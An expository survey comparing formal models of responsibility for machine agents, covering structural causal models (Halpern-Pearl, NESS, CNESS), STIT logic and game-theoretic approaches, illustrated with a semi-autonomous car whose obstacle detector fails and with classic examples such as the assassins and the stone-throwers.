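# Formal models of responsibility for machine agents: causal, game-theoretic, STIT and temporal-logic approaches compared

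## What a formal model of responsibility has to decide

A formal model of responsibility is a mathematical description of a situation and a rule for identifying who is responsible for how it ended. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists build these models mainly for bad outcomes that several agents bring about together, such as an overgrazed pasture, a polluted river or a collision at a junction. In this literature, an agent is anything the modeller treats as choosing among actions, such as a person, a program, a robot or even one component of a car. The outcome is the state of affairs for which someone may have to answer. A coalition is any set of agents, and its members need not share a plan or know of one another.

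People use "responsible" in several senses, and formal models capture only some of them. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, describe a scientist who drops a tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. If a fly in her eye made her stumble, she is causally responsible, because she is part of the chain of events. If she is a terrorist who dropped the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, meaning that others would be justified in blaming or punishing her. She also has a role responsibility, a duty to check the tubes for cracks and see that the room is properly sealed, whether or not an accident happens.

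Much of the formal work aims at a sense of responsibility between the causal and the moral. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, calls it responsibility for consequences, meaning the responsibility an agent has for a particular outcome of a particular action. This excludes a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on the ship and a parent's responsibility for a child, since neither person needs to have caused anything.

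### The usual conditions

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) define an agent as morally responsible for an outcome if and only if its conduct came from an appropriately autonomous choice, the conduct was a causal factor for the outcome, and the agent had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists a causal connection, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. The combined conditions are control, causal contribution, knowledge and an available alternative. Braham and van Hees leave knowledge out of their definition only because they assume it. Their agents know every action open to everyone and what each combination leads to, and are ignorant only of what the others will do.

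Each condition has a corresponding excuse. Suppose a train hits a car that has crossed the line illegally, and someone dies. The train driver helped cause the death, but according to Beckers he could not have known this would happen. In another case, a self-driving car has broken brakes and there are barriers on both sides of the road, so it cannot avoid a pedestrian. Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), in *Responsibility of AI Systems*, conclude that holding its software responsible would be unjustified. Philosophers call the requirement in this second case the principle of alternative possibilities, and Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, note that ethicists often use it to define individual responsibility.

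The conditions are hard to separate, though. Dastani and Yazdanpanah change their case so that the car could physically turn away in time, but a building hides the pedestrian. The car then has no reason to turn, and its ignorance may excuse it, unless it could have got information about what was round the corner from another vehicle or a roadside sensor. Braham and van Hees acknowledge that their own three conditions overlap, because on their theory of causation an agent's conduct can be a causal factor only if another course of action was open.

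Agreement on the list also settles less than one might expect. Beckers writes the conditions as a schema. An agent who performs action *a* is responsible for outcome *o* if

- it had control over *a*;
- *a* caused *o*;
- it believed that it could have avoided being responsible for *o* by performing some alternative action *a′*.

The last clause mentions responsibility, so the schema is circular until someone spells that clause out. One version requires the agent to have believed that *o* would not happen if it did *a′*. A weaker version requires only the belief that *a′* would not *cause* *o*. Suppose an assassin is certain that a second assassin will fire whatever she does. She cannot believe that holding her fire would save the victim, but she can believe that it would keep her from being a cause of the death. She is therefore responsible only under the weaker version. The causal clause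 also has to be spelled out, because theorists disagree about what makes an event an actual cause, meaning one that brought about the outcome in the particular case.

### Before and after, one agent and many

The question "What is a person responsible for?" can be about fault or about duties, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Formal models draw a related distinction between backward responsibility, assigned once the outcome is known, and forward responsibility, assessed before anyone acts. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) calls the corresponding procedures attribution and anticipation. An agent deciding what to do cannot use attribution, because attribution needs a finished history. In anticipation, the agent considers what the others might do and works out which outcomes it could be responsible for, so that it can choose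 to avoid the bad ones. Unlike anticipation, attribution also requires full knowledge of every agent's strategy under the paper's definitions, which is hard to obtain when some of the agents are people.

Forward responsibility can also be used to assign tasks to agents who have the power to carry them out, rather than to predict blame. This second use is closer to the everyday idea of a duty. Dastani and Yazdanpanah, for example, make Alec and Bob responsible for a hospital's supply of masks because the two of them can prevent any shortage.

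A formal model also has to decide how to treat outcomes to which many people contribute. It is hard to determine who was responsible for what in such cases, a difficulty that political philosophers since Dennis Thompson (1980) have called the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia's standard example from computing is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part. One operator had become so used to cryptic error messages that she ignored them. The investigators, Leveson and Turner, found it hard to blame any single person.

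A modeller can respond to such cases by assigning responsibility to a coalition, dividing it among the members, or insisting that a careful enough analysis will find responsible individuals. Braham and van Hees take the third approach. They think philosophers who claim that a group is responsible while none of its members is (a situation later called a responsibility void) have usually skipped the formal analysis.

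Responsibility is also weaker than blame. On Beckers's account, an agent must be responsible for an outcome to be blameworthy for it, but can be responsible without being blameworthy. To determine blame, a theory must also take into account how bad the outcome was, whether it was worse than whatever the action prevented, and how great a burden acting otherwise would have placed on the agent.

"Liability" has a legal and a technical meaning. In the legal literature that Dastani and Yazdanpanah cite, an agent is liable only if it acted knowingly and in line with its preferences. In Parker and colleagues' purely formal definition, an accuser names another strategy that would have prevented the outcome, given what everyone else did. The agent is liable only if that strategy would also have served the agent's ranked values at least as well, whatever the others might have done.

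### Why machines call for exact definitions

The debate about machines goes back to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that learning systems open a responsibility gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, it becomes less reasonable to hold people responsible for computer systems as the systems grow more complex and people become less able to control them or intervene in what they do. It isn't obvious that the machine itself can be held responsible instead, so there may be nobody who can be.

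Lauwaert and Oimann argue that a person can lose control and still be responsible. Suppose a driver who knows she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control of the car at that moment, but most people would hold her responsible because she knew the risk and chose to take it. They argue that the same is true of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. This is a good argument against Matthias's general claim, but it depends on the harm being foreseeable, and Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. They also distinguish a true gap, in which nobody is responsible, from the problem of many hands, in which people are responsible but it is hard to find out who and how much, as after a ferry disaster with a dozen contributing failures.

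Lauwaert and Oimann think it absurd at present to hold machines morally responsible, because blame and punishment cannot affect them. Beckers avoids this obstacle by requiring less of the machine. In people, the control condition raises the dispute over free will and determinism. For current AI systems he gives it a "more mundane form", in which any action that results from the correct operation of the system's program is under the system's control. He models this with one variable that ranges over the possible actions, and assumes that a system that is running successfully controls the variable's value.

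This makes the definitions usable on software without a theory of machine minds, but calling a program responsible in such a model means only that its action, beliefs and options were related to the outcome in a specified way. It does not settle whether punishing the program would make sense or which human should be held liable.

Beckers wants a definition that people can apply to AI systems and that the systems can use when making decisions, so it has to be written in a language a program can compute with. Dastani and Yazdanpanah are also thinking of the courts, where they expect judges to go on settling responsibility in practice, but with automated tools to help them in cases involving many interacting vehicles.

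Vague standards quickly become inadequate in such cases. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) describe two autonomous vehicles approaching a snowy junction. Each may fail to stop even if it brakes, the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Neither brakes, and they collide. We may be able to judge by common sense whether the vehicle with the better chance of stopping bears more of the responsibility, but not how much more.

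### Four families of models

The models share a few concepts. A strategy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it may face. A game, as Braham and van Hees define it, consists of a set of players, a set of possible outcomes, a set of strategies for each player, a function that maps every combination of strategies to an outcome, and each player's ranking of the outcomes. A possible world is one complete way things could be. Logicians use possible worlds to represent knowledge. An agent knows something if it is true in every world the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one.

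Four families of models build on this stock, and they start from different places.

| Family | What it takes as basic | Question for a case |
|---|---|---|
| Structural causal models | Variables, and equations that say how each depends on the others | Did this agent's action cause the outcome? |
| STIT logic ("seeing to it that") | Moments of choice, and the possible futures that each choice leaves open | Did the agent's choice guarantee the outcome, whatever the others did? |
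| Game theory | Players, strategies, and the outcome of every combination | Could the agent have prevented the outcome by playing differently? |
| Temporal logics of strategic ability, such as ATL | States of a system, and the joint moves that lead from one to the next | Which coalition could have kept the outcome from ever coming about, and from what point? |

ATL is alternating-time temporal logic. LTLf, a related logic, describes finite runs of events and appears in models of planning. Dastani and Yazdanpanah sort the approaches into two broad perspectives, an event-oriented one that starts from what happened and an agent-oriented one that starts from what agents and coalitions were able to do. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) makes much the same distinction. Agents are responsible in a causal model if they caused the outcome, and in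 a game structure if they had a strategy to prevent it.

In every family of models, the modeller makes a substantive choice before any definition applies. Braham and van Hees illustrate this with a puzzle from the philosopher Helen Beebee. A neighbour promises to water a plant, forgets, and the plant dies. The neighbour's failure to water it looks like a cause of its death, but by the same reasoning so does the Queen of England's, since she did not water it either. If the game's only players are the neighbour and the plant's owner, the Queen's responsibility cannot be assessed, so the modeller decides whose conduct is open to judgement by choosing the players.

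### A car with a silent detector

Kerkhove and colleagues describe a case simple enough to analyse with all four approaches. A human driver and an automatic driving assistant jointly control a semi-autonomous car, and an obstacle detection system signals to the assistant when something is in the way. In the original version, the driver is distracted, the detector works, the assistant brakes and there is no collision. The adaptation below adds one variable, a fault in the detector, so that the case ends in a collision.

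Every variable is either 1 (true) or 0 (false). The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

| Variable | Equation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle (O), attention (Att), fault (F) | set from outside the model | Is the road blocked? Is the driver attentive? Is the detector faulty? |
| Driver keeps driving (HD) | HD := ¬O ∨ (O ∧ ¬Att) | The driver brakes only for an obstacle, and only when attentive |
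| Detector signals (ODS) | ODS := O ∧ ¬F | The detector signals when there is an obstacle and no fault |
| Assistant keeps driving (DA) | DA := HD ∧ ¬ODS | The assistant drives on when the driver does and the detector is silent |
| Collision (Col) | Col := O ∧ HD ∧ DA | The car hits the obstacle if driver and assistant both keep driving |

In this case there is an obstacle (O = 1), the driver is distracted (Att = 0) and the detector is faulty (F = 1). The driver therefore keeps driving (HD = 1), and the detector gives no signal (ODS = 0). Because the driver is driving and there is no signal, the assistant keeps driving too (DA = 1), and the car hits the obstacle (Col = 1). Of the eight possible combinations of values for the three outside variables, only this one ends in a collision.

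In the game version of the same story, Kerkhove and colleagues count three agents, the driver, the detector and the assistant, each with two moves. The driver and detector move first, then the assistant. With the obstacle in place there are again eight ways to play. Two of them end in a collision because the driver and the assistant both keep driving, one with a signal from the detector and one without. The play in which the assistant ignores a signal cannot occur under the equations, which fix what the assistant does. The game includes it because it also records what the assistant could do.

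A formal model also has to account for what the assistant knows. If the detector is the assistant's only source of information about the road, the assistant cannot tell whether the detector is silent because the road is clear or because the detector is broken. Whichever of these possible worlds it is in, it cannot rule out the other.

The table leaves out the people who designed, tested and serviced the detector, so they cannot count as responsible under any definition applied to this model, just as the Queen cannot in the two-player game about the plant. It is less clear whether the detector itself should count as an agent. Kerkhove and colleagues treat their detector as one, but theirs works. Beckers ties control to the correct operation of a program, which a faulty detector lacks by assumption. A modeller can either list the detector as an agent and treat its silence as a move, or treat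 the fault as part of the environment, like the obstacle.

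## Causing the outcome: structural causal models

A structural causal model has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, whose values come from equations. In the car case, the obstacle, the driver's attention and the detector's fault are exogenous, which makes the fault part of the environment. The driver's move (HD), the detector's signal (ODS), the assistant's move (DA) and the collision (Col) are endogenous.

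### Equations and interventions

A model M consists of a set U of exogenous variables, a set V of endogenous variables, a range of values for each variable, and a function for each endogenous variable that gives its value from the values of all the other variables. A context u assigns a value to every exogenous variable. Most authors consider only acyclic models, in which no variable depends on itself through a chain of others. The context then determines the value of every variable, because one can compute the values in order, starting with the variables that depend only on exogenous ones.

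An equation works in one direction only. The assistant's move helps determine whether there is a collision, but ruling out the collision by force would not make the assistant brake. An intervention, written X ← x, deletes the equation for X, puts the constant x in its place and leaves every other equation as it was. The formula

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x] φ

means that φ is true in model M and context u after this intervention. For the car, (M, u) ⊨ [ODS ← 1] Col = 0. With the signal forced on, the assistant's equation gives DA = 0, and the car stops.

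Forcing a signal does not repair the fault, because an intervention changes only what lies downstream of it. But people sometimes reason backwards, inferring that if the signal had been different, the detector would have been in a different state. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) therefore restates the definition below so that it also applies in frameworks that allow such reasoning.

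### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The standard legal test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened but for the event. The test fails when something else would have produced the same outcome. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a more general definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) simplified it. Counterexamples and rival proposals keep appearing, but *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) still describes the Halpern-Pearl definition as the most influential account.

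Let X stand for one endogenous variable or several. Under the modified definition, X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ are both true in (M, u).
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other endogenous variables, with actual values w, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

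AC2 is a but-for test with some of the facts held at their actual values. If the test is met with W empty, X = x is a but-for cause. AC3 rules out causes with unnecessary parts. Halpern remarks that without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

The earlier versions also let the analyst freeze variables at values they never had, which produced unwanted causes. In one of Halpern's examples, three switches, each with three positions, control a lamp that lights when at least two of them are in the same position. Two switches match and the third does not. The earlier versions count the odd switch as a cause of the light, because changing it could have turned the lamp off if one of the others had been set to match it. The modified definition does not allow that hypothetical setting.

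In the car example, the driver, the assistant and the detector are each but-for causes of the collision. Setting HD or DA to 0 prevents it directly. Setting ODS to 1 also prevents it, because the assistant's equation still applies, so the assistant brakes. If DA were held at 1, changing ODS would make no difference, but AC2 only requires that some choice of W works, and here the empty set does.

The definition applies only to endogenous variables, so the obstacle, the inattention and the fault cannot be causes in this model. Kerkhove and colleagues add endogenous copies of the obstacle and the driver's attention. If the modeller does the same for the fault, all three also become but-for causes. Causation alone therefore does little to narrow down who is responsible for this collision.

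### Two bullets and two stones

Suppose two assassins shoot a victim through the heart at the same moment. Let A₁ and A₂ stand for the shots and D for the death, with D := A₁ ∨ A₂. Neither shot is a but-for cause, even with the other held fixed at its actual value, because the victim survives only if neither assassin fires. Under the modified definition, the cause is the pair of shots, and each shot is only part of a cause.

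Halpern thinks that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to such a part, and Beckers reads the definition the same way when he applies it to responsibility. Similarly, if a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, any eight of the winner's voters together form a cause, because the result would have changed if those eight had voted for the loser. Chockler and Halpern base degrees of responsibility on counts of this kind.

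This verdict depends on which variables the modeller includes. In another of Halpern's examples, lightning and an arsonist's match start a forest fire together, and either would have been enough. Suppose the modeller adds a variable for "match without lightning" and makes the fire depend on either the lightning or that variable. The lightning is now a cause by itself, and the match is not even part of a cause. Halpern defends this result by arguing that the extra variable shows that the modeller is interested only in whether lightning was to blame. The result is worrying for assigning responsibility, because the same addition would clear one of the two assassins although nothing about the shooting has changed.

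In preemption, only one of two competing processes runs to completion. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The equation BS := ST ∨ BT, in which the bottle shatters if either of them throws, has the same form as the assassins' equation and cannot tell the two throwers apart. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for whether each stone hits the intact bottle:

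- SH := ST (Suzy's stone hits if she throws)
- BH := BT ∧ ¬SH (Billy's hits if he throws and hers has not hit)
- BS := SH ∨ BH (the bottle shatters if either stone hits)

Billy's stone did not hit, so BH = 0. If we hold BH at 0 and set ST to 0, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. No similar change makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's stone actually hit and the bottle shatters whatever he does.

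Halpern and Pass use the example of a loan to defend freezing BH, which may look like a trick for getting the right answer. An applicant's gender may affect the decision through salary, and also through a prejudice about who repays. To measure the effect through salary alone, one holds the applicant's perceived reliability at its actual value. Freezing BH similarly isolates the causal path through Suzy's own stone.

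### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different repair of the but-for test in 1985. On his NESS test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, translates this into structural equations. A set of values is sufficient for Y = y if fixing those values guarantees Y = y, whatever values the other endogenous variables take. X = x then *directly* NESS-causes Y = y if there are further conditions W = w such that

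- X = x, W = w and Y = y all actually hold;
- X = x and W = w together are sufficient for Y = y;
- W = w alone is not.

This works well for over-determination. Each assassin's shot is sufficient for the death by itself, and the empty set is not, so each shot is a full cause.

However, the direct test cannot handle indirect causation. Braham and van Hees use the NESS test in games that map the players' strategies directly to an outcome, and Beckers treats such a game as a causal model with a single equation. When a model contains intermediate steps, the direct test excludes anything that works through them, because sufficiency must hold under every change to those steps. For example, the silent detector contributes to the collision only through the assistant, and forcing the assistant to brake prevents the collision even if the detector stays silent. The direct test therefore excludes the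 detector but still counts the driver and the assistant as causes.

A single equation also handles conditional plans badly. In a case Beckers considers, modelled on those of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith while Black stands ready to manipulate Jones into shooting Smith if the poisoning does not happen. If the equation is that Smith dies when Jones poisons him or Black adopts his plan, both men's strategies are causes, although Black never had to act. Beckers accepts that games in extensive form, which set out the moves in order, may be able to represent the difference between the two strategies.

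Wright intended causation to pass along chains. In the full NESS definition, X = x causes Y = y if a chain of direct NESS-causes leads from X = x to Y = y. The detector's silence is therefore a cause of the collision again, because it directly causes the assistant to keep driving, which directly causes the collision.

But allowing chains counts too many things as causes. In a variant of the assassins' story, the first bullet kills the victim, who collapses, so the second bullet misses. The equations have the same structure as those for the bottle. If the first assassin holds her fire and the second kills the victim, then holding fire directly causes the first bullet not to hit, which directly causes the second bullet to hit the still-standing victim, which causes the death. Holding fire is therefore a NESS-cause of the death, a result that Beckers calls absurd.

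His counterfactual NESS definition (CNESS) adds the requirement that the agent's conduct changed how the outcome came about, even if it did not change whether it came about. Formally, X = x must NESS-cause Y = y along some path *p*, and there must be an alternative value x′ that would not have NESS-caused Y = y along *p* or along any path made up only of variables from *p*. When the first assassin holds her fire, the path to the death runs through both bullets. Had she fired, she would have caused the death along a shorter path through her own bullet, and every variable on that path is also on the longer one, so holding fire is not a cause. When she fires and kills, the path runs through her bullet alone. Holding fire would have led to the death only through the second bullet, which is not on that path, so her shot is a cause.

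### Two cases against Halpern-Pearl

CNESS and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition give the same result for the stone throwers, but Beckers describes two types of case that he thinks only CNESS, his own definition, handles correctly.

In the first, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots it, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B does not shoot, and C does. Halpern and Pearl deny that A's loading was a cause. Beckers then supposes that C shoots only because B does not, so that D := (A ∧ B) ∨ C and C := ¬B. If B had shot, C would not have, and the prisoner would have died only if the gun was loaded. The pair "A loads and B does not shoot" therefore passes AC2, while neither half passes alone, and A's loading becomes part of a cause. Yet the loaded gun played no role in the death in either version. Halpern could reply that part of a cause is not a cause, but then neither of the assassins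 who fired together would count as a cause.

In the second case, from Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang leader orders his gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot at once. Any one shot would have been enough to kill the victim. The leader's action is a but-for cause because nobody would have shot without it, so AC3 excludes every larger set that contains it. A member's shot fails AC2 by itself, since the leader would have killed the victim anyway, so the members' shots are not even parts of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "morally intolerable". Under the NESS and CNESS definitions, each member's shot is a cause.

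A small change to the car produces the same structure. Suppose the car is so heavy that it stops in time only if the driver and the assistant both brake, so that Col := O ∧ (HD ∨ DA). The assistant still drives on when the driver does and the detector is silent. The driver's failure to brake is a but-for cause, because if the driver had braked, the assistant would have braked too. The assistant's failure is not even part of a cause. A machine that follows a person's lead could often escape causal responsibility this way. Halpern's method of adding variables would repair the verdict. If the model includes a variable for "only the driver keeps driving", held fixed at its actual value of 0, the assistant becomes a cause, but the modeller has to know beforehand that the variable is needed.

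The definitions give the following verdicts on whether each piece of conduct is a cause of the bad outcome.

| Conduct | But-for | Modified Halpern-Pearl | Direct NESS | NESS | CNESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either shot, when the bullets strike together | No | Part of a cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The first assassin's shot, when the second bullet misses | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The second assassin's shot, when it misses | No | No | No | No | No |
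| The first assassin's holding fire, when the second kills | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| A's loading, when C shoots because B does not | No | Part of a cause | No | No | No |
| A gang member's shot | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The detector's silence, in the original car | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

CNESS gives the intuitive answer in every row, which counts in its favour, though Beckers chose several of these cases to show that it does. Halpern doubts that anyone can argue convincingly that any one definition is right, and thinks the most one can do is show that a definition is useful.

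Some tool builders keep the Halpern-Pearl definition and add a filter. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system for tracing harm caused by fleets of AI-controlled machines to particular commands. The system first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, then applies the modified Halpern-Pearl definition to the rest. This should exclude A's loaded gun as well as Billy's throw. Du and Chen prove that their combined test agrees with NESS on monotone models, roughly those in which an additional contributing act can never undo the outcome. The proof does not cover the loaded-gun case, which is not monotone because C shoots only if B does not.

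### Failing to act

Definitions of causation matter here because many theorists hold that responsibility requires it. The argument has two premises:

1. An agent is responsible for an outcome only because of something it did or failed to do.
2. An act or omission can make an agent responsible for an outcome only by causing that outcome.

It follows that an agent is responsible only for what it caused. The first premise excludes cases like that of a ship's captain, who answers for everything that happens on board. Anyone who accepts the second must treat omissions as causes, since people are plainly responsible for some of the things they let happen.

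Structural equations can easily represent omissions. HD = 1 means that the driver keeps driving, but it could equally mean that the driver fails to brake, and no equation would change. However, too many omissions count as causes. For example, when a plant dies because neither the neighbour nor the Queen of England waters it, each failure is a but-for cause and a necessary element of the same sufficient set. If the model includes a variable for the Queen, her failure is a cause under every definition in the table.

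Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that there must be more to causation than structural equations, and added a theory of what normally happens. In the version he later developed with Christopher Hitchcock, an event is a cause only if the imagined situation that reveals the dependence is at least as normal as what actually happened. It would be normal for a neighbour to keep a promise to water a plant, but not for the Queen to water it, so only the neighbour's omission can count as a cause of the plant's death. Whittle (2018) argues instead that if what counts as a cause varies with context, a single causal condition can cover both acts and omissions.

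With these solutions, a causal finding can give less independent support to a judgement of fault. If the neighbour's watering counts as normal because of the promise, the neighbour's duty already partly determines what counts as the cause of the plant's death.

Du and Chen include a variable for an omission only where a duty required action, such as a supervisor's duty to send a halt command. They also report the breach of a duty separately from its effect. If the car's assistant had also been broken and would have ignored any signal, the detector's silence would have made no difference. No definition in the table would then count the silence as a cause, but whoever neglected to service the detector would still have breached a duty.

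One can also reject the second premise. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, examines the legal theorist Andrew Simester's view that omissions can be causes. Stark thinks the law needs a fuller explanation of why it should treat them as causes, instead of making failure to prevent a result a separate ground of responsibility. On that separate ground, the neighbour is responsible for the plant's death without having caused it.

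But this does not solve the problem of the Queen. Bonicalzi and De Caro (2024), in *Agency without Action*, point out that any of us could knowingly help to prevent a great many bad events. They consider whether a person's role, among other things, might determine which of these omissions we answer for. Whether or not omissions are causes, then, a modeller needs an account of who was supposed to do what, which the equations do not contain.

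### Are equations enough?

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, argue that structural equations are too weak to represent agency, knowledge and the order of events naturally. The equations for the bottle do not show whether Suzy and Billy knew about each other, or whether Billy threw only because he had seen Suzy throw.

They also object to freezing BH. Billy's stone missing the bottle is not anyone's decision, so they think it should have no part in deciding who is responsible. They compare only the agents' strategies, and hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible. They support this with the example of two assassins who shoot at the same time, neither knowing of the other. Physics may determine which bullet arrives first, but they think we would hold both assassins responsible, morally and legally.

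Their strongest example concerns a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin sees this and adds poison only to make the bodyguard look good, and the person survives. If the poison is held fixed and the antidote removed, the person dies, so every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition makes the antidote a cause of the survival. But the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote. In Baier and colleagues' game, the assassin's conditional plan stays fixed when the bodyguard's move changes, so no individual is responsible for the survival. Halpern agrees that his definition gives an unreasonable answer here and uses normality to correct it. Despite its success above, CNESS also makes the antidote a cause, because the antidote guarantees survival through its own causal path.

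Causal modellers have better answers to the other points. Freezing BH only separates one causal route from another and does not treat a stone as an agent. A modeller can still restrict responsibility to variables that stand for agents' choices, which Kerkhove and colleagues distinguish from other variables. Beckers says that the assassin whose bullet misses did not cause the death but is still to blame for shooting. Many legal systems similarly distinguish murder from attempted murder. Anyone who thinks luck should not affect responsibility will side with Baier and colleagues, but that is a moral disagreement that a more expressive formalism would not settle.

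The order of events is a smaller problem. Halpern notes that a modeller can use a separate variable for each moment, or let the context determine whose stone arrives first. If Billy throws only when he sees Suzy throw, the equation for his throw can express that too.

Causal models must be extended to represent an agent's knowledge. Beckers adds a probability distribution to represent what the agent believed. Halpern and Pass extend the definition to statements about beliefs, and *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) cites work in logics of action that defines causes from an individual agent's perspective.

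Without such additions, an intervention can represent a choice that the agent could not sensibly have made. Setting DA to 0 makes the assistant brake in the one case where the road is blocked and the detector is broken. But the assistant cannot tell a broken detector from a clear road, so to be sure of braking in that case, it would have to brake whenever the detector was silent.

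## Guaranteeing the outcome: the logic of seeing to it that

Structural equations fix what the assistant does once the driver and the detector have acted. STIT logic instead gives every agent a choice among possible futures. An agent is responsible for an outcome if its choice guaranteed that outcome, whatever anyone else did. Naumov and Tao (2023) describe this as responsibility for what a person made unavoidable, and contrast it with responsibility for what the person could have prevented.

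### Moments, histories and choices

STIT logic represents time as a tree of moments. Each moment has a single past but may have several possible futures. A history is a complete path through the tree, representing one way the world could go. Many histories can pass through the same moment *m*. A statement such as "there will be a collision" may be true on some of them and false on others, so it has a truth value only at a pair *m/h*, where *h* is a history passing through *m*.

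At each moment, an agent's available actions divide the histories through that moment into non-overlapping cells. By acting, the agent rules out every history outside one cell but does not control which history inside that cell becomes real. Canavotto (2020), in *Where Responsibility Takes You*, gives the example of Alice, who picks the ace of spades from fifty-two cards lying face up. She rules out the histories in which she holds a different card but leaves open which card her opponent will take.

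Let C(*i*, *m/h*) be the cell that agent *i* chooses at *m* on history *h*. The two central operators then have these truth conditions:

- □*p* ("*p* is settled") is true at *m/h* if *p* is true at *m/h′* for every history *h′* through *m*.
- [*i*]*p* ("*i* sees to it that *p*") is true at *m/h* if *p* is true at *m/h′* for every history *h′* in C(*i*, *m/h*).

A choice at *m* also cannot separate two histories that run together beyond *m* and divide only later.

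Taken alone, [*i*]*p* is too generous, because it makes every agent see to it that 1 + 1 = 2. John Horty and Nuel Belnap's deliberative version of the operator therefore adds that *p* was not settled:

[*i*]*p* ∧ ¬□*p*

Canavotto traces the name to Aristotle's remark that we can deliberate only about future things that could be otherwise. Streit, in *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT*, calls the same formula active responsibility. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, associates the active form with contributions and the passive form with omissions. But the formula itself does not distinguish doing from not doing. Refusing to brake is a choice, so a driver whose refusal guarantees a collision is actively responsible for it.

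An agent can also be actively responsible for something it could not have prevented. *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit* (Sergot, 2021) describes a bomb that explodes if either of two people presses a button, and both do. Each guaranteed the explosion, and it was not settled beforehand, since both could have held back. But neither could have prevented it alone. The two assassins whose bullets strike together are in the same position, so STIT logic agrees with the NESS test that each is fully responsible.

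### Choosing together

A group's choice is the intersection of its members' choices, which contains only the histories that every member's action leaves open:

C(*G*, *m/h*) = the set of histories that lie in C(*i*, *m/h*) for every *i* in *G*

The group sees to it that *p* if *p* is true on all of them.

Streit illustrates this with a car parked on a hill in neutral. If Alice and Bob both push it, it rolls down and crashes into a wall, but neither is strong enough to move it alone. There are four possible worlds, each standing for one history through the moment of choice. In this table, the rows are Alice's choices and the columns are Bob's.

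| | Bob pushes | Bob does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Alice pushes | *w₁*: crash | *w₂*: no crash |
| Alice does not push | *w₃*: no crash | *w₄*: no crash |

Both push, so *w₁* is the actual world. Alice's choice leaves *w₁* and *w₂* open, and there is no crash in *w₂*, so she did not guarantee the crash. Bob did not either, because his choice leaves *w₃* open, and there is no crash there. The intersection of their choices contains only *w₁*, so together they did guarantee the crash. Since the crash was avoidable, the pair is actively responsible, though neither member is individually.

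Adding people to a group can only shrink the intersection, so any larger group that includes Alice and Bob also guarantees the crash, even if the extra member was asleep at home. To exclude such members, Sergot follows Belnap and Michael Perloff in considering only minimal groups, which would no longer guarantee the outcome if they lost any member. Anyone who belongs to at least one minimal group is a contributor, and everyone else is a bystander.

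In one of Sergot's examples, a bomb explodes only if an officer and one of her own technicians press their buttons together. Two officers and a technician press, but the technician works for only one of the officers. That officer and the technician form the only minimal group, so the other officer is a bystander even though she pressed too. Sergot proves that one can also find the same contributors by looking for the smallest groups whose choices the remaining agents needed to guarantee the outcome. He compares this second method to the NESS test.

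### The independence of agents

Standard STIT logic assumes that agents who choose at the same moment are independent. For every combination of available actions, one per agent, there must be at least one history in which the agents perform them all. Sergot reports two arguments for this axiom. Ming Xu holds that an option is a real alternative only if taking it is exclusively up to the agent. Belnap and Perloff hold that one agent's options can depend on another's choice only if that choice came earlier.

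The axiom implies that if an agent guarantees an outcome, nobody else choosing at that moment could have prevented it. It also implies that one agent cannot deliberately see to it that another deliberately sees to something, so the logic cannot represent one agent making another act within a single moment of choice.

Sergot considers the independence axiom a technical requirement that is easy to avoid. In one of his models, two agents can each move or stay, but one combination of these options, both moving, is impossible. A defender of the axiom could reply that a more detailed model would show one agent moving first and so preventing the other from moving. Sergot answers that we sometimes treat actions that happen in sequence as simultaneous, and that independence is then unwanted.

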